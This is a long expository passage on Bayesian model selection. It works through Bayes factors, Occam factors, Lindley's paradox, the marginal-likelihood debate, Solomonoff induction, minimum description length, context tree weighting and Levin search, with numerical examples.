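With 20 flips, the penalty for one parameter is 1.50, compared with 1 under Akaike's criterion. The implied Bayes factor for 16 heads is 47.2/√20, which is again 10.6.

This agreement is partly luck. The criterion leaves out the agent's prior, which amounts to assuming a particular prior density at the best fit. For a bias of 0.8 the assumed density is 0.997, almost the same as the uniform prior's 1. For a bias of 0.55 it is 0.80, so with 11 heads the criterion favours the fair coin by 4.0 to one instead of 3.4. The criterion remains popular because it takes little computation. *Automated Model Discovery via Multi-modal & Multi-step Pipeline* (2025) calls the approach widely adopted.

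### Mercury's orbit

In *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, Jefferys and Berger (1992) applied the Bayes factor to a historical choice between theories. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun advances a little with each orbit, and nineteenth-century astronomers found that Newton's theory left a small part of this advance unexplained. They proposed an undiscovered planet, a ring of matter around the sun, a slightly flattened sun, or a law of gravity with an exponent not quite equal to 2. Each proposal had at least one quantity astronomers could adjust to match the observations. Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, had no such quantity and predicted an extra advance of 42.9 arc-seconds per century (an arc-second is 1/3,600 of a degree).

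Jefferys and Berger took the observed value from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who argued against relativity. Poor reported 41.6 arc-seconds, with an error equivalent to a standard deviation of 2.0. Under Einstein's theory, the probability density of this observation is 0.16.

The adjustable Newtonian theory makes no definite prediction until it has a prior. Jefferys and Berger chose a bell curve centred on zero, because small departures from such a well-established theory are more believable than large ones. They set its standard deviation at 50 arc-seconds, since an effect as large as 100 would have disturbed the orbits of Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. Averaged over this prior, the density of the observation is 0.0056, so the Bayes factor is 28.6 in favour of Einstein. With its free quantity set to exactly 41.6, the adjustable theory would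 have fitted better than Einstein's, with a density of 0.20. Its Occam factor, the averaged density divided by this best-fit density, is about 0.03.

Jefferys and Berger also checked whether the result depends on the choice of 50, which a critic could call arbitrary. They found that the Bayes factor never falls below 27.76, whatever the width. They then dropped the assumption of a bell curve. For any prior that is symmetric about zero and declines on both sides, the Bayes factor favours Einstein's theory by at least 15 to one.

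These limits apply only to priors centred on zero. An astronomer with independent evidence for a ring of the right mass would have had a prior concentrated near 42, and the observation would have given them almost no reason to prefer either model. Harold Jeffreys, also in 1921, argued that there was not enough matter near the sun for such a ring.

### How the width of the prior changes the verdict

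In other cases the width of the prior decides the result. Suppose a million flips give 501,500 heads, three standard deviations above an even split. A fair coin deviates that much in either direction only 0.27% of the time, so an ordinary significance test rejects it. The best-fitting coin has 90 times the fair coin's likelihood. But with a uniform prior on the bias, the Bayes factor is 8.9 in favour of the fair coin. The data determine the bias so precisely that nearly all the coins in the flexible class fit very badly, and the Occam factor is about 0.001.

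Now suppose the agent had allowed only biases between 0.49 and 0.51. The same flips would give the same estimate of the bias, 0.5015 give or take 0.0005. But the prior would cover a range fifty times narrower, so the average likelihood would be fifty times higher, and the Bayes factor would become 5.6 in favour of a biased coin.

Statisticians call the conflict between the significance test and the Bayes factor Lindley's paradox, or the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Berger and Sellke (1987) treat it as the extreme example of how misleading significance levels can be, but they also call the choice of the prior's scale particularly troubling. *Bayesian Model Comparison* gives a general formula for measuring a quantity that the simple model sets to zero. If the measurement has a standard error of σ and lies λ standard errors from zero, and the flexible model's prior has a standard deviation of Σ,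 much larger than σ, then

log Bayes factor for the simple model ≈ log(Σ/σ) − λ²/2

Making the prior ten times wider multiplies the odds for the simple model by ten, whatever the measurement was. There is no limit to this effect, so an agent that tries to express complete ignorance with an infinitely wide prior will always choose the simple model.

The verdict should depend partly on the prior's width, because different widths can express different hypotheses. A uniform prior from 0 to 1 means that the coin could just as easily have been nearly two-headed, while the narrow prior describes a coin that someone made slightly uneven. Observing 501,500 heads supports only the second hypothesis over a fair coin. The difficulty arises when the agent has no such hypothesis in mind and picks the width for convenience, because the verdict then depends on an arbitrary choice.

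*Bayesian Model Comparison* recommends taking the prior's width from the theory that introduces the parameter, and checking whether other plausible widths lead to the same conclusion. If the theory doesn't suggest a width, the agent can look for the prior that most favours the flexible class among those that are symmetric about the simple model's value and have a single peak there. For 16 heads in 20 flips, this prior is uniform from about 0.11 to 0.89 and raises the Bayes factor against the fair coin only from 10.3 to 12.2, the maximum possible under those two restrictions.

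### Whether the marginal likelihood predicts future accuracy

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. They think the marginal likelihood is the right tool for testing fixed hypotheses, as in the Mercury case. But they argue that machine-learning researchers often use it to guess which model will predict best after training, and that it is a poor guide to this even when the prior is reasonable.

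Their argument starts from the fact that the marginal likelihood is also the product of the probabilities the class gives each observation after seeing the earlier ones, like the 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … for the ravens. With the uniform prior on bias, the probability of heads on the next flip is (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2), and multiplying 20 such predictions gives the same 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ as before. The first few predictions count as much as the last few, even though they depend almost entirely on the prior and someone choosing a trained model cares only about predictions like the last ones.

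Lotfi and colleagues therefore propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which scores a model only on its predictions after an initial part of the record. Suppose 20 flips give 11 heads, six of them in the first ten flips. The full Bayes factor favours the fair coin by 3.4 to one. If the agent uses the first ten flips only for learning and scores the other ten, the factor drops to 1.5, because the first ten have already narrowed the flexible class's distribution over the bias. Berger and Pericchi had used a similar method to obtain Bayes factors from infinitely wide priors.

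In one experiment, Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of waves with nine frequencies, the higher ones mostly faint. They compared a nine-frequency class with a three-frequency class, using the same prior for the strength of every wave. The nine-frequency class followed the true curve much more closely, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the three-frequency class. The three-frequency class continued to have the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297 points. With 85 points used for learning, the conditional log marginal likelihood was higher for the nine-frequency class, at 28.9 against 11.45.

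They also found a simpler fix, which was to give the nine-frequency class a prior under which the higher frequencies were probably faint. With that prior, the class predicted well from the start. So in this experiment the marginal likelihood correctly indicated that the original prior was bad. It was misleading only as a forecast of how well the class would predict once the data had outweighed that prior.

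The problem was larger in a test with 25 image-recognition networks. Changing the width of the prior on the weights barely affected the networks' accuracy but changed their ranking by marginal likelihood. Networks with higher marginal likelihoods tended to be more accurate under a narrow prior but less accurate under a wide one. Lotfi and colleagues had to estimate these marginal likelihoods with Laplace's method, which is unreliable for neural networks, so estimation errors may explain part of the problem.

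Averaging over a prior also gives no protection if the agent chooses the prior after looking at the data. On 16 heads, a class that contains only the 0.8 coin beats the fair coin by 47 to one. This is the same trick as relabelling the best-fitting cubic to escape Akaike's penalty. In a more realistic case, Lotfi and colleagues trained a small neural network to set the centre of a prior over curves so as to maximise the marginal likelihood. The resulting model fitted the training points but made confident, wrong predictions everywhere else. Lotfi and colleagues do not expect the conditional marginal likelihood to prevent this.

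Fong and Holmes had already proved, in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, that the log marginal likelihood is equivalent to a cross-validation score averaged over every possible size of the held-out set, including sizes that leave almost no data to learn from. This result helps explain the disagreement. *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a blog post responding to Lotfi and colleagues, argues that their conditional marginal likelihood is so close to cross-validation that it may offer little beyond it. The post also reports that, because of a bug, the first version of the network experiment computed an ordinary score on held-out data instead of the conditional marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues corrected this and replied that the pattern was the same, that most of their other experiments used exact calculations, and that they had never meant to replace cross-validation. Still,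 the score computed by mistake had tracked the networks' accuracy better than the corrected one did.

The post adds a small regression experiment in which every criterion failed at some point. The marginal likelihood did not select the best of three priors, and the conditional version, which used half of the available data for learning, selected it only after four-fifths of the data had come in. The post recommends matching the score to the purpose. This seems right, and it suggests a use for the marginal likelihood that Lotfi and colleagues say little about. An agent that starts with no data and has to predict while it learns will make those poor early predictions, and the marginal likelihood scores them along with all its later ones.

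*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends the marginal likelihood with PAC-Bayes theorems, which put an upper limit on the error a model is likely to make on new data. A higher marginal likelihood gives a tighter limit. Lotfi and colleagues accept the theorems but deny that they justify choosing models by marginal likelihood. Upper limits on two models' errors do not establish which error is smaller. The primer says the debate is far from over. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) likewise lists as an open problem how closely the marginal likelihood follows performance on new data.

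### Computing the integral

Estimating the marginal likelihood is the most computationally demanding part of Bayesian model selection when each likelihood evaluation requires running a simulation, according to *Likelihood Level Adapted Estimation of Marginal Likelihood for Bayesian Model Selection* (2025).

The obvious method is to draw parameter values at random from the prior and average their likelihoods. A few thousand draws are plenty for the coins, but with 20 parameters random draws can fail as badly as a grid. If the data confine each parameter to a tenth of its prior range, hardly any draws land where the likelihood is high, and the estimate is useless. Importance sampling draws from another distribution and reweights the results to correct for the difference, but it works well only if the agent already knows roughly where the posterior lies.

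More elaborate methods approach the posterior in stages. Thermodynamic integration and annealed importance sampling pass through a series of distributions between the prior and the posterior. Nested sampling converts the many-dimensional integral into a one-dimensional one. For typical cosmology problems, *Bayesian Model Comparison* estimates that thermodynamic integration needs up to 10 million likelihood evaluations and nested sampling about 100,000. Neither is practical if each evaluation takes an hour. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues knew of no sampling method that had succeeded on models with millions of parameters.

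When the simple model is the flexible class with one parameter fixed, the Savage–Dickey density ratio offers a shortcut. It compares the flexible class's posterior and prior densities at the fixed value. For the coins, the density at a bias of 0.5 is 1 before the flips and 0.097 after 16 heads, which gives the exact Bayes factor of 1/0.097, or 10.3. With many extra parameters, however, the posterior density is hard to estimate.

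Laplace's method uses only one peak and its curvature, so it goes wrong if there are several peaks. Lotfi and colleagues demonstrate this with a model whose predictions depend on the sine of its parameter, which makes equally good values recur at regular intervals. As the prior widens, it includes more of these values, and the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant. Laplace's estimate keeps falling because it counts only one peak. Neural networks have many such peaks, and so many parameters that even the curvature has to be approximated. The BIC is cruder still, and in practice it tends to favour classes that are too loosely constrained.

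Variational methods fit a convenient distribution q to the posterior and calculate the average log-likelihood under q minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the prior. The result is never higher than the true log marginal likelihood, and the shortfall is the divergence of q from the true posterior. If q is a single bell curve and the posterior has many peaks, the shortfall can be large. The shortfall can also differ between classes, so the agent may rank them wrongly.

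### Whether people penalise flexible explanations

People who compared explanations by averaging would sometimes reject a flexible explanation even when its best version fit as well as its rival. Some older findings suggest that people do this. *Perceptual estimation obeys Occam's razor* cites evidence that people sort what they perceive into a small number of categories and add a new one only when the pattern of stimuli changes radically. In *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle*, participants learned relationships that changed without warning. When the relationship was constant, a constant function best described their behaviour, although a straight line or a quadratic could have matched it. But the researchers used Bayesian model selection to reach this result, so some of the preference for simplicity may come from their analysis rather than the participants.

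Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, measured the preference more directly. In each trial, a computer chose one of two shapes, picked a location on it, and scattered ten dots around that location. The 202 participants saw both shapes and the dots, and had to say which shape the dots came from. In one version, the shapes were a point and a line. If the centre of the dots is equally far from both, the point is the better guess, because most of the line is further from the dots than the point is.

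For a long record, the penalty in the log marginal likelihood splits into terms for the number of dimensions, the length of the shape, whether the best-fitting location is at an end, and how the shape curves near the dots. Each version of the task tested mainly one of these terms. Piasini and colleagues measured how strongly each term affected people's choices, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means weighing it as an ideal Bayesian would. The averages were 4.66 for dimensions, 0.23 for length, 1.12 for ends and 2.21 for curvature. Participants therefore penalised extra dimensions much more than an ideal Bayesian would, and length much less. Those whose weights were furthest from 1 tended to make more mistakes, especially with dimensions and curvature.

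The participants can't have learned much of this during the experiment. They received feedback only after every 100 trials, and an ideal observer that used the penalties would have been only about 1% more accurate than one that went by distance. A second group of 201 people were told to choose whichever shape was closer to the centre of the dots, which made flexibility irrelevant. They still penalised flexibility, with averages of 2.29, 0.19, 0.89 and 2.27, whereas neural networks trained on this version of the task did not.

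eLife published the paper with its reviews. One reviewer noted that the experiment used only four pairs of shapes and questioned whether sensitivity to these terms amounts to a preference for simpler shapes. Piasini and colleagues answered that the terms for ends and curvature vary with the position of the dots, so the four pairs cover a wide range of cases. They added that participants tended to choose the simpler shape when both were equally far from the dots.

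Another reviewer doubted that people could calculate such penalties on the spot, and wondered whether they use rules of thumb that work better for some terms than for others. That would fit the uneven results, but Piasini and colleagues replied that the length penalty may not be hard to compute in this task, since it is just the logarithm of the line's length measured in units of the dots' scatter. People neglected the length term most, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

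## Spreading belief over infinitely many models

Bayes' rule needs a prior weight for every candidate model, and an agent can assign these weights even when there are infinitely many candidates. It can number the models and give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. All these weights are positive, and they sum to 1. P(D) becomes an infinite sum of prior weights times likelihoods. Since the probability of a record never exceeds 1, neither does the sum, and Bayes' rule works as it did for two coins. Critics sometimes object that the rule can't select among infinitely many models, so whoever draws up a short list makes the real selection. The list can in fact be infinite, though the choice of which models to include still matters a great deal.

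The agent can't give all the models the same weight, because the weights must add up to 1, and infinitely many equal weights add up to infinity if they are positive and to zero if they are zero. At most 1,000 models can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, and at most a million can have a weight of one millionth or more, so in whatever order the agent lists the models, the weights must eventually fall below any given positive level and stay there. Ranking models by weight therefore satisfies Gilboa and Samuelson's condition that each model have only finitely many others above or level with it.

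Shrinking weights, like that condition, do not by themselves favour simple models. But if each level of complexity has only finitely many models, the agent can't keep giving large weights to ever more complicated ones.

(A class such as all coins, with every bias between 0 and 1, is too large to list at all. There the agent spreads a density over the biases, as in the earlier examples, and no single bias has a positive weight.)

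### Programs as models

In the 1960s the American machine learning researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a set of models and a way of weighting them that would suit any problem. The models are computer programs. The agent first fixes a programming language that can express any computation. Each program in this language writes out a sequence one symbol at a time, and may use a supply of random bits to do so. The probabilities of the sequences it might write make up a model. The program for a fair coin copies out its random bits, while the program for the doubling rule ignores them. Every program is a finite string of bits, so the agent could in principle list them all in order of length.

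The length in bits of the shortest program for a model is its Kolmogorov complexity, K. Solomonoff's scheme gives the model a weight of 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight. To see why these weights have a finite sum, suppose someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular 20-bit program is 2^−20, or about one in a million. If no program in the language is the beginning of another, the tosses can't spell out two programs at once, so the chances for all programs sum to at most 1. Without that restriction, the 2^n strings of each length n would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

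The universal mixture averages the predictions of all these models. Its probability for a record D is

mixture probability of D = sum over all models of (weight × model's probability of D)

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) divide every weight by the total, which makes the weights sum to exactly 1 and never lowers any of them.

The weights are updated by Bayes' rule, as usual. Suppose that a 10-bit program treats the record as fair coin tosses and a 30-bit program predicts every bit with certainty. The coin program starts with 2^20 (about a million) times the weight of the longer program. Each correct prediction by the longer program halves that ratio. After 20 correct predictions the two have equal weight, and after 30 the longer program has 1,024 times the weight of the coin program.

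The doubling rule and a polynomial that continues with 7 fit the observations 1, 2, 4, 8 equally well, so their relative probability depends only on their prior weights. If the polynomial's shortest program is 40 bits longer, the doubling rule has about a trillion times the polynomial's weight, and the agent expects 16 next.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents the mixture as a combination of two old principles. Epicurus's principle is to keep every theory consistent with the observations, and Occam's razor is to prefer the simplest. Neither is enough alone. When a watch shows one o'clock, it may be right, or it may be three o'clock and the watch two hours slow, or ten o'clock because a friend set the watch forward as a joke. Someone who believed all such explanations equally couldn't use the watch to tell the time. The mixture keeps every explanation but gives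 less weight to the more elaborate ones.

### A limit on the total error

The main argument for averaging in this way is a limit on how much the agent's forecasts can differ from the true probabilities. It applies to any mixture over a countable set of models, provided that the true model is one of them. Let w be the true model's prior weight. The mixture's probability for a record is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of those terms comes from the true model. So for every possible record D,

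mixture probability of D ≥ w × true probability of D

The ratio of the true probability to the mixture's is at most 1/w, so its natural logarithm is at most ln(1/w). This logarithm is a sum with one term for each observation, and the expected value of each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the mixture's forecast from the true probabilities. The expected total of these divergences is therefore at most ln(1/w), however many forecasts there are.

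The last step replaces the divergence with the squared error, which is easier to picture. The squared error of a forecast is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the true probability and the forecast probability. It is never larger than the divergence in natural units, so the total expected squared error over an endless series of forecasts is at most ln(1/w).

If the shortest program for the true model is 20 bits long and has a weight of 2^−20, the limit is 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9. With two possible outcomes, a forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.02 to the total, so the agent can expect to make at most 693 such forecasts ever. The theorem does not determine when they will come, so a bad one could still follow a long run of good forecasts.

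The limit is easier to understand for a deterministic process. Suppose the agent always predicts the bit to which the mixture assigns the higher probability. Whenever the agent is wrong, the mixture gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the record falls by at least half. That probability can't fall below 2^−20, because the true model has a weight of 2^−20 in the mixture and gives the record a probability of 1. The agent therefore makes at most 20 mistakes.

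Good forecasts also lead to good decisions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* bounds the total expected loss of an agent that loses between 0 and 1 on each decision and always minimises its expected loss under the mixture. The square root of this total exceeds the square root of the total for an agent who knows the true probabilities by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), which is about 5.3 for the 20-bit model. If the agent who knows the probabilities has a total expected loss of 10,000, the agent using the mixture has one of at most about 11,080.

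By the same formula, considering more models raises the limit slowly. With 1,000 equally weighted candidates the limit is ln 1,000, or 6.9, and with a million it only doubles, to 13.8. The *Treatise* still recommends the smallest set that contains the truth, because needless candidates take weight from the relevant ones and make early forecasts worse.

### What the universal mixture costs

No program can compute the universal mixture's forecasts. If one could, Gilboa and Samuelson's contrary process, which outputs the opposite of whatever the agent predicts, would also be a program and so one of the models in the mixture. The mixture could then make only a limited number of mistakes in predicting that process, yet it would be wrong about every bit.

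An agent can still approximate the mixture. In *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, Poland and Hutter use a version that includes programs that may stop producing output partway. With this version, the agent can run all the programs for longer and longer, adding to its estimate of the record's probability as they produce results. The estimate rises towards the right value, but the agent never knows how far below it the estimate is, because a program that has produced nothing for a billion steps may still produce output.

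Even a close approximation to the universal mixture can have a much weaker error guarantee. Li and Teng considered any predictor whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mixture is at most η bits, such as a neural network trained to imitate the mixture. They proved that when a particular model is true, the predictor's total squared error is at most about 1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w). For the 20-bit model and an η of only 0.001, this limit is about 1,170, compared with 13.9 for the exact mixture.

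The extra error can be that large, up to a constant factor. Li and Teng chose an opening sequence to which the mixture assigns very low probability. They then built a predictor that follows the mixture everywhere except after that opening, where it makes a long run of fifty-fifty guesses. The guesses hardly affect its average performance, because the opening is so rare. But in a world where the opening is certain to occur, every guess is a bad forecast. If worlds occur as often as their prior weights suggest, the expected extra error is only of order η. So a predictor that scores very well on average may still fail badly in an unusual environment.

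The weights also depend on the programming language. A model with a 20-bit program in one language might need 500 bits in another. The invariance theorem limits this difference. In any universal language A, one can write an interpreter, a program that runs programs written in another language B. If the interpreter takes c bits, every model's shortest program is at most c bits longer in A than in B. Changing from B to A therefore divides a model's weight by at most 2^c and adds at most c × ln 2 to the limit on total error.

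This is enough to preserve the long-run guarantee. Every computable model has a positive weight in every universal language, so agents using different languages will all converge on the true probabilities if the process is computable. It helps little with short records, though. An interpreter of 1,000 bits would allow 693 units of additional squared error, and a factor of 2^1,000 in the models' weights can reverse any preference that four numbers could support. One could design a language with a very short command for the polynomial and only long programs for doubling, and an agent using it would expect 7 after 1, 2, 4, 8.

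The theorem gives no reason to avoid such a language, though most people would call it contrived, so the preference for 16 rests partly on a judgement about which languages are natural. The agent must at least choose the language before seeing the data. Otherwise it can give the best-fitting model a short name afterwards, which is the same trick as relabelling the best cubic.

Finally, the guarantee requires that the true model be computable. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives this as a reason to use such a large set, since it leaves out almost no hypothesis that one could state. An agent can sometimes predict well even when the true process is outside the set. If a coin's chance of heads is a number that no program can compute, programs can still contain its first ten or hundred digits and predict, for a very long time, almost as well as if they had the exact number.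 Such close substitutes are not always available, and an agent smaller than its world may be unable to run any model of the whole world.

### Choosing the shortest description

An agent that selects one model instead of averaging needs a rule for choosing it. Under the minimum description length principle (MDL), the agent chooses the model that gives the shortest total description of the data. This description states the model, which takes K bits, and then states the data with the help of the model. An efficient code uses about −log2 p bits for something of probability p, so data that the model predicted well take few bits.

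If the longer of the two programs compared earlier perfectly predicts a 30-bit record, describing the record takes 30 + 0 = 30 bits with that program and 10 + 30 = 40 bits with the coin program, so MDL chooses the longer program. It would not do so for a record of 20 bits or fewer.

Minimising K − log2(likelihood) is the same as maximising 2^−K × likelihood, so with these weights MDL chooses the model with the highest posterior probability. Such a model always exists, even among infinitely many, because only finitely many models have a prior weight above any given level. The Bayesian information criterion's penalty for each parameter is ½ log2 n bits. This is about how many bits it takes to state the parameter as precisely as the data determine it, which is to within about 1/√n.

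According to *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, people often use such a selector because they can't compute the mixture or even approximate it efficiently. In *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, Poland and Hutter (2005) point out that people also search approximately for the shortest description when they train a neural network with a penalty against overfitting and then predict with that network alone.

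Poland and Hutter proved that the selector's forecasts also converge to the true probabilities if the true model is among the candidates. But the best general limit on a selector's total expected squared error grows in proportion to 1/w, whereas the mixture's error is at most ln(1/w). For an agent that predicts with one chosen model, they obtained a limit of 21/w. If w is 2^−20, that limit is about 22 million, compared with 13.9 for the mixture.

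A high limit on the error does not prove that the error ever gets that high, so Poland and Hutter also constructed bad cases. In one, the true model always predicts 1. Each false model predicts 1 until its own switching point and 0 from then on. The first switches at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on. All models have equal weight. Suppose there are 1,000 models, 999 of them false. At every step before the last switch, one of the remaining models predicts 0 and the others predict 1.

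The mixture gives 0 a probability of 1/1,000 at the first step, 1/999 at the second, and so on, and its total squared error is about 1.3. Poland and Hutter tested a selector that adds each possible next bit to the record and scores it by the best single model of the result. The two bits always tie, so the selector gives each a probability of 1/2 for 999 steps, with a total squared error of 499.5. An agent that picks one of the tied models, and always happens to pick the one that switches next, does even worse and is wrong 999 times in a row.

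The selector does so badly because each mistake may rule out only one model. When the mixture mispredicts a deterministic process, the mistake rules out models that held at least half of the remaining weight. If a language has about a million programs of 20 bits or fewer, a selector might have to try nearly all of them one at a time, whereas the mixture makes at most 20 mistakes.

The example depends on equal weights, however. Weights based on program length would favour the true model, since printing 1s forever takes a shorter program than most of the switching rules do, and the selector would choose it early. The problem can still arise with these weights if the true model needs a long program. Poland and Hutter's limits also cover selection among all programs.

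Their second example is closer to ordinary statistics. The true coin is fair, and the other candidates have chances of heads of 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, each half as far from 0.5 as the last. With N such alternatives and equal weights, the selector's total squared error in its probability of heads is at least (N − 4)/84, so it still grows in proportion to 1/w. However, the error at each toss falls steadily, roughly as one over the number of tosses, and the total is large only because tiny errors add up over a very long time. Poland and Hutter call this tolerable in practice. They also cite results for independent observations, such as coin tosses, showing that the error at each step falls quickly if the prior weights shrink fast enough. Selection is therefore a reasonable shortcut when the leading models make similar predictions, but it is risky when they agree on everything so far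 and disagree completely about what comes next.

### A large mixture that an agent can compute

For some sets of models, an agent can compute the average over all the models without listing them. The best-known method is context tree weighting, which *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) introduced for compressing data. Each model predicts the next bit from the last few bits, called the context, and the models differ in how much of the context they use. One model may ignore the past, while another may look at the last bit and, only if that bit was 0, also look at the bit before it.

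Each such model is a tree. The root either stops or splits according to the last bit, and each side of a split can stop or split again, up to some maximum depth D. Each end point, or leaf, has a coin of unknown bias for the next bit. A tree of depth up to D is either a single leaf or a split with any tree of depth up to D − 1 on each side, so the number of trees for each D is the square of the number for D − 1, plus one. There is one tree for D = 0, then 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 for D = 1 to 5, and about 210 billion for D = 6.

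At each choice between stopping and splitting, the prior gives each option a probability of 1/2. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes the same prior as 2 to the power of minus the tree's code length, since recording each choice takes one bit. With a maximum depth of 2, the tree that ignores the past has a weight of 1/2 and the other four trees have 1/8 each.

Suppose the agent sees 00 followed by 11001100, and uses the first two bits only as context. The pattern repeats every four bits, and the last two bits are enough to predict the next one. For the coin at each leaf, the method predicts a 1 with probability (number of 1s + ½)/(number of bits + 1), counting only bits that followed that context. This rule comes from a prior that slightly favours strongly biased coins. The agent could score the five trees separately:

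| What the next bit depends on | Prior | Marginal likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.0011 | 13.7% |
| The last bit | 0.125 | 0.0005 | 1.8% |
| The last bit and, if it was 0, the one before | 0.125 | 0.0033 | 10.6% |
| The last bit and, if it was 1, the one before | 0.125 | 0.0033 | 10.6% |
| The last two bits | 0.125 | 0.0198 | 63.4% |

Multiplying each prior by its marginal likelihood and adding up the results gives the record a probability of 0.0039. Context tree weighting gets the same number from one pass through the largest tree, starting at the bottom:

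- Each of the four two-bit contexts occurred twice, with the same bit following both times. The probability of this is 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375, which is the score of each bottom node.
- After a last bit of 0, the next bits were 1, 0, 1, 0. A single coin gives these a probability of 0.0234, while the two nodes below give 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.1406. The node's score is the average of the two, 0.0820. The node for a last bit of 1 has the same score.
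- At the root, a single coin gives the whole record a probability of 0.0011, and the two nodes below give 0.0820 × 0.0820 = 0.0067. The average is 0.0039.

To forecast the next bit, the agent adds a 1 to the record, recalculates the root's score and divides the new score by the old one. This gives a probability of 0.75 for a 1, which fits the pattern.

The recursion works because a tree's marginal likelihood is a product with one factor for each leaf. Each side of a split has a score that sums over all possible smaller trees. Multiplying the two sums gives one term for every pair of smaller trees, and each pair forms one larger tree. At depth 5 the agent keeps scores for 63 nodes instead of 458,330 trees, and a new bit changes only the scores of the six nodes on its path. Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian context trees*, prove that the root's score is exactly the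 average over all the trees and all their parameters, for any finite number of symbols. They also show that replacing each sum with a maximum finds the single most probable tree. They applied their methods to about four million observations of a neuron's firing, with contexts of up to 1,500 steps. The recursion is still used, for instance in *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026).

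The earlier argument about total error also applies to this mixture, but here the agent must learn the coins' biases as well. If the next bit depends on the last two, specifying the tree takes 3 bits, and learning the four biases over 1,000 observations adds about 20 more. The mixture's expected log-probability is therefore at most about 23 bits below the true model's, or an average of 0.023 bits per forecast.

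*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* used context trees to build a working version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans its actions with the universal mixture. The context includes the agent's own actions. Replacing the programs with trees makes the agent computable, but it also leaves out many simple patterns. For example, a very short program can print a sequence with a 1 at every position that is a perfect square and 0s elsewhere. A tree of depth 20 can't predict the later 1s, because once the gaps are longer than 20, the previous 20 bits are all 0s before every 1 and also before many of the 0s.

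### Charging programs for their running time

The speed prior, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, is another way to make averaging computable. It keeps all the programs but gives slow ones less weight. In a simple version, each program prints one fixed sequence, and a program of K bits that needs t steps to print the record has a weight of (2^−K)/t. Needing 1,000 steps instead of one reduces a program's weight about as much as adding ten bits to its length.

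An agent can compute this average as precisely as it likes. Programs that need more than T steps have a total weight of at most 1/T, so the agent can stop after T steps and know how much weight it could have missed. The limit on error still holds, but it is looser. Suppose the true program has 20 bits and takes n² steps to print n bits. Over the first 1,000 bits, its weight falls from 2^−20 to about 2^−40, and the agent makes at most 39 mistakes instead of 20. As the record gets longer, the limit grows only with the logarithm of the running time.

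The process that runs the agent's own calculation and outputs the opposite can still defeat this agent. But that process must take at least as long as the agent's calculation, so the agent gives it very little weight. The larger problem is the number of steps the calculation takes. A patternless record of 100 bits has a probability of around 2^−100 or less, so the agent would need more than 2^100 steps before the probability it had not yet counted became small by comparison.

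Levin search, which Leonid Levin described in 1973, looks for one good program instead of averaging over all of them. It runs in phases, and in phase i it gives each program of length K up to i bits 2^(i−K) steps, so a program one bit shorter gets twice as many steps. Because no program is the beginning of another, phase i takes at most 2^i steps. The search stops when some program reproduces the record.

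Suppose a 20-bit program can do this in 1,000 steps. It gets enough time in phase 30, and all the phases up to that point take fewer than 2^31 steps, or about two billion. A computer running a billion steps a second would need about two seconds. No other search method can be faster by more than a constant factor, but that factor doubles with each additional bit in the program's length. The same computer might need 75,000 years to find a 60-bit program that also runs in 1,000 steps.

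## Searching with only one or two models in hand

Levin search has to run a huge number of short programs before it reaches a long one, and context trees handle only one kind of model. A much more limited agent can keep one model in use, compare it with one alternative at a time, and switch when the alternative is better. Laskey analysed this procedure under the name "search and revise".

The agent has a list of candidate models with prior weights. At each step, it forecasts the next observation with its current model and draws one alternative from the list at random. After seeing the observation, it multiplies each model's prior by the likelihood of all the observations so far under that model, and keeps the model with the higher product. If they tie, it keeps the current model. The agent doesn't need P(D) because it cancels in the comparison.

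Suppose a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, and the candidates are coins with chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, all with equal priors. The agent starts with the worst of them. The numbers in brackets are the likelihoods for the record so far:

| Toss | Current model | Alternative | Model kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.3 (0.300) | 0.5 (0.500) | 0.5 |
| Tails | 0.5 (0.250) | 0.3 (0.210) | 0.5 |
| Heads | 0.5 (0.125) | 0.7 (0.147) | 0.7 |
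| Tails | 0.7 (0.044) | 0.5 (0.063) | 0.5 |
| Heads | 0.5 (0.031) | 0.3 (0.013) | 0.5 |
| Heads | 0.5 (0.016) | 0.7 (0.022) | 0.7 |

The agent adopts the true model at the third toss, drops it at the fourth and adopts it again at the sixth. The 0.7 model beats the 0.5 model whenever heads make up more than 60.3% of the record, and it beats the 0.3 model whenever they make up more than half. Since the coin's real chance of heads is 0.7, the proportion of heads will eventually rise above 60.3% and stay there. After that, the agent will keep the 0.7 model once it draws it. There is still about a 2% chance that the proportion is below 60.3% after 100 tosses.

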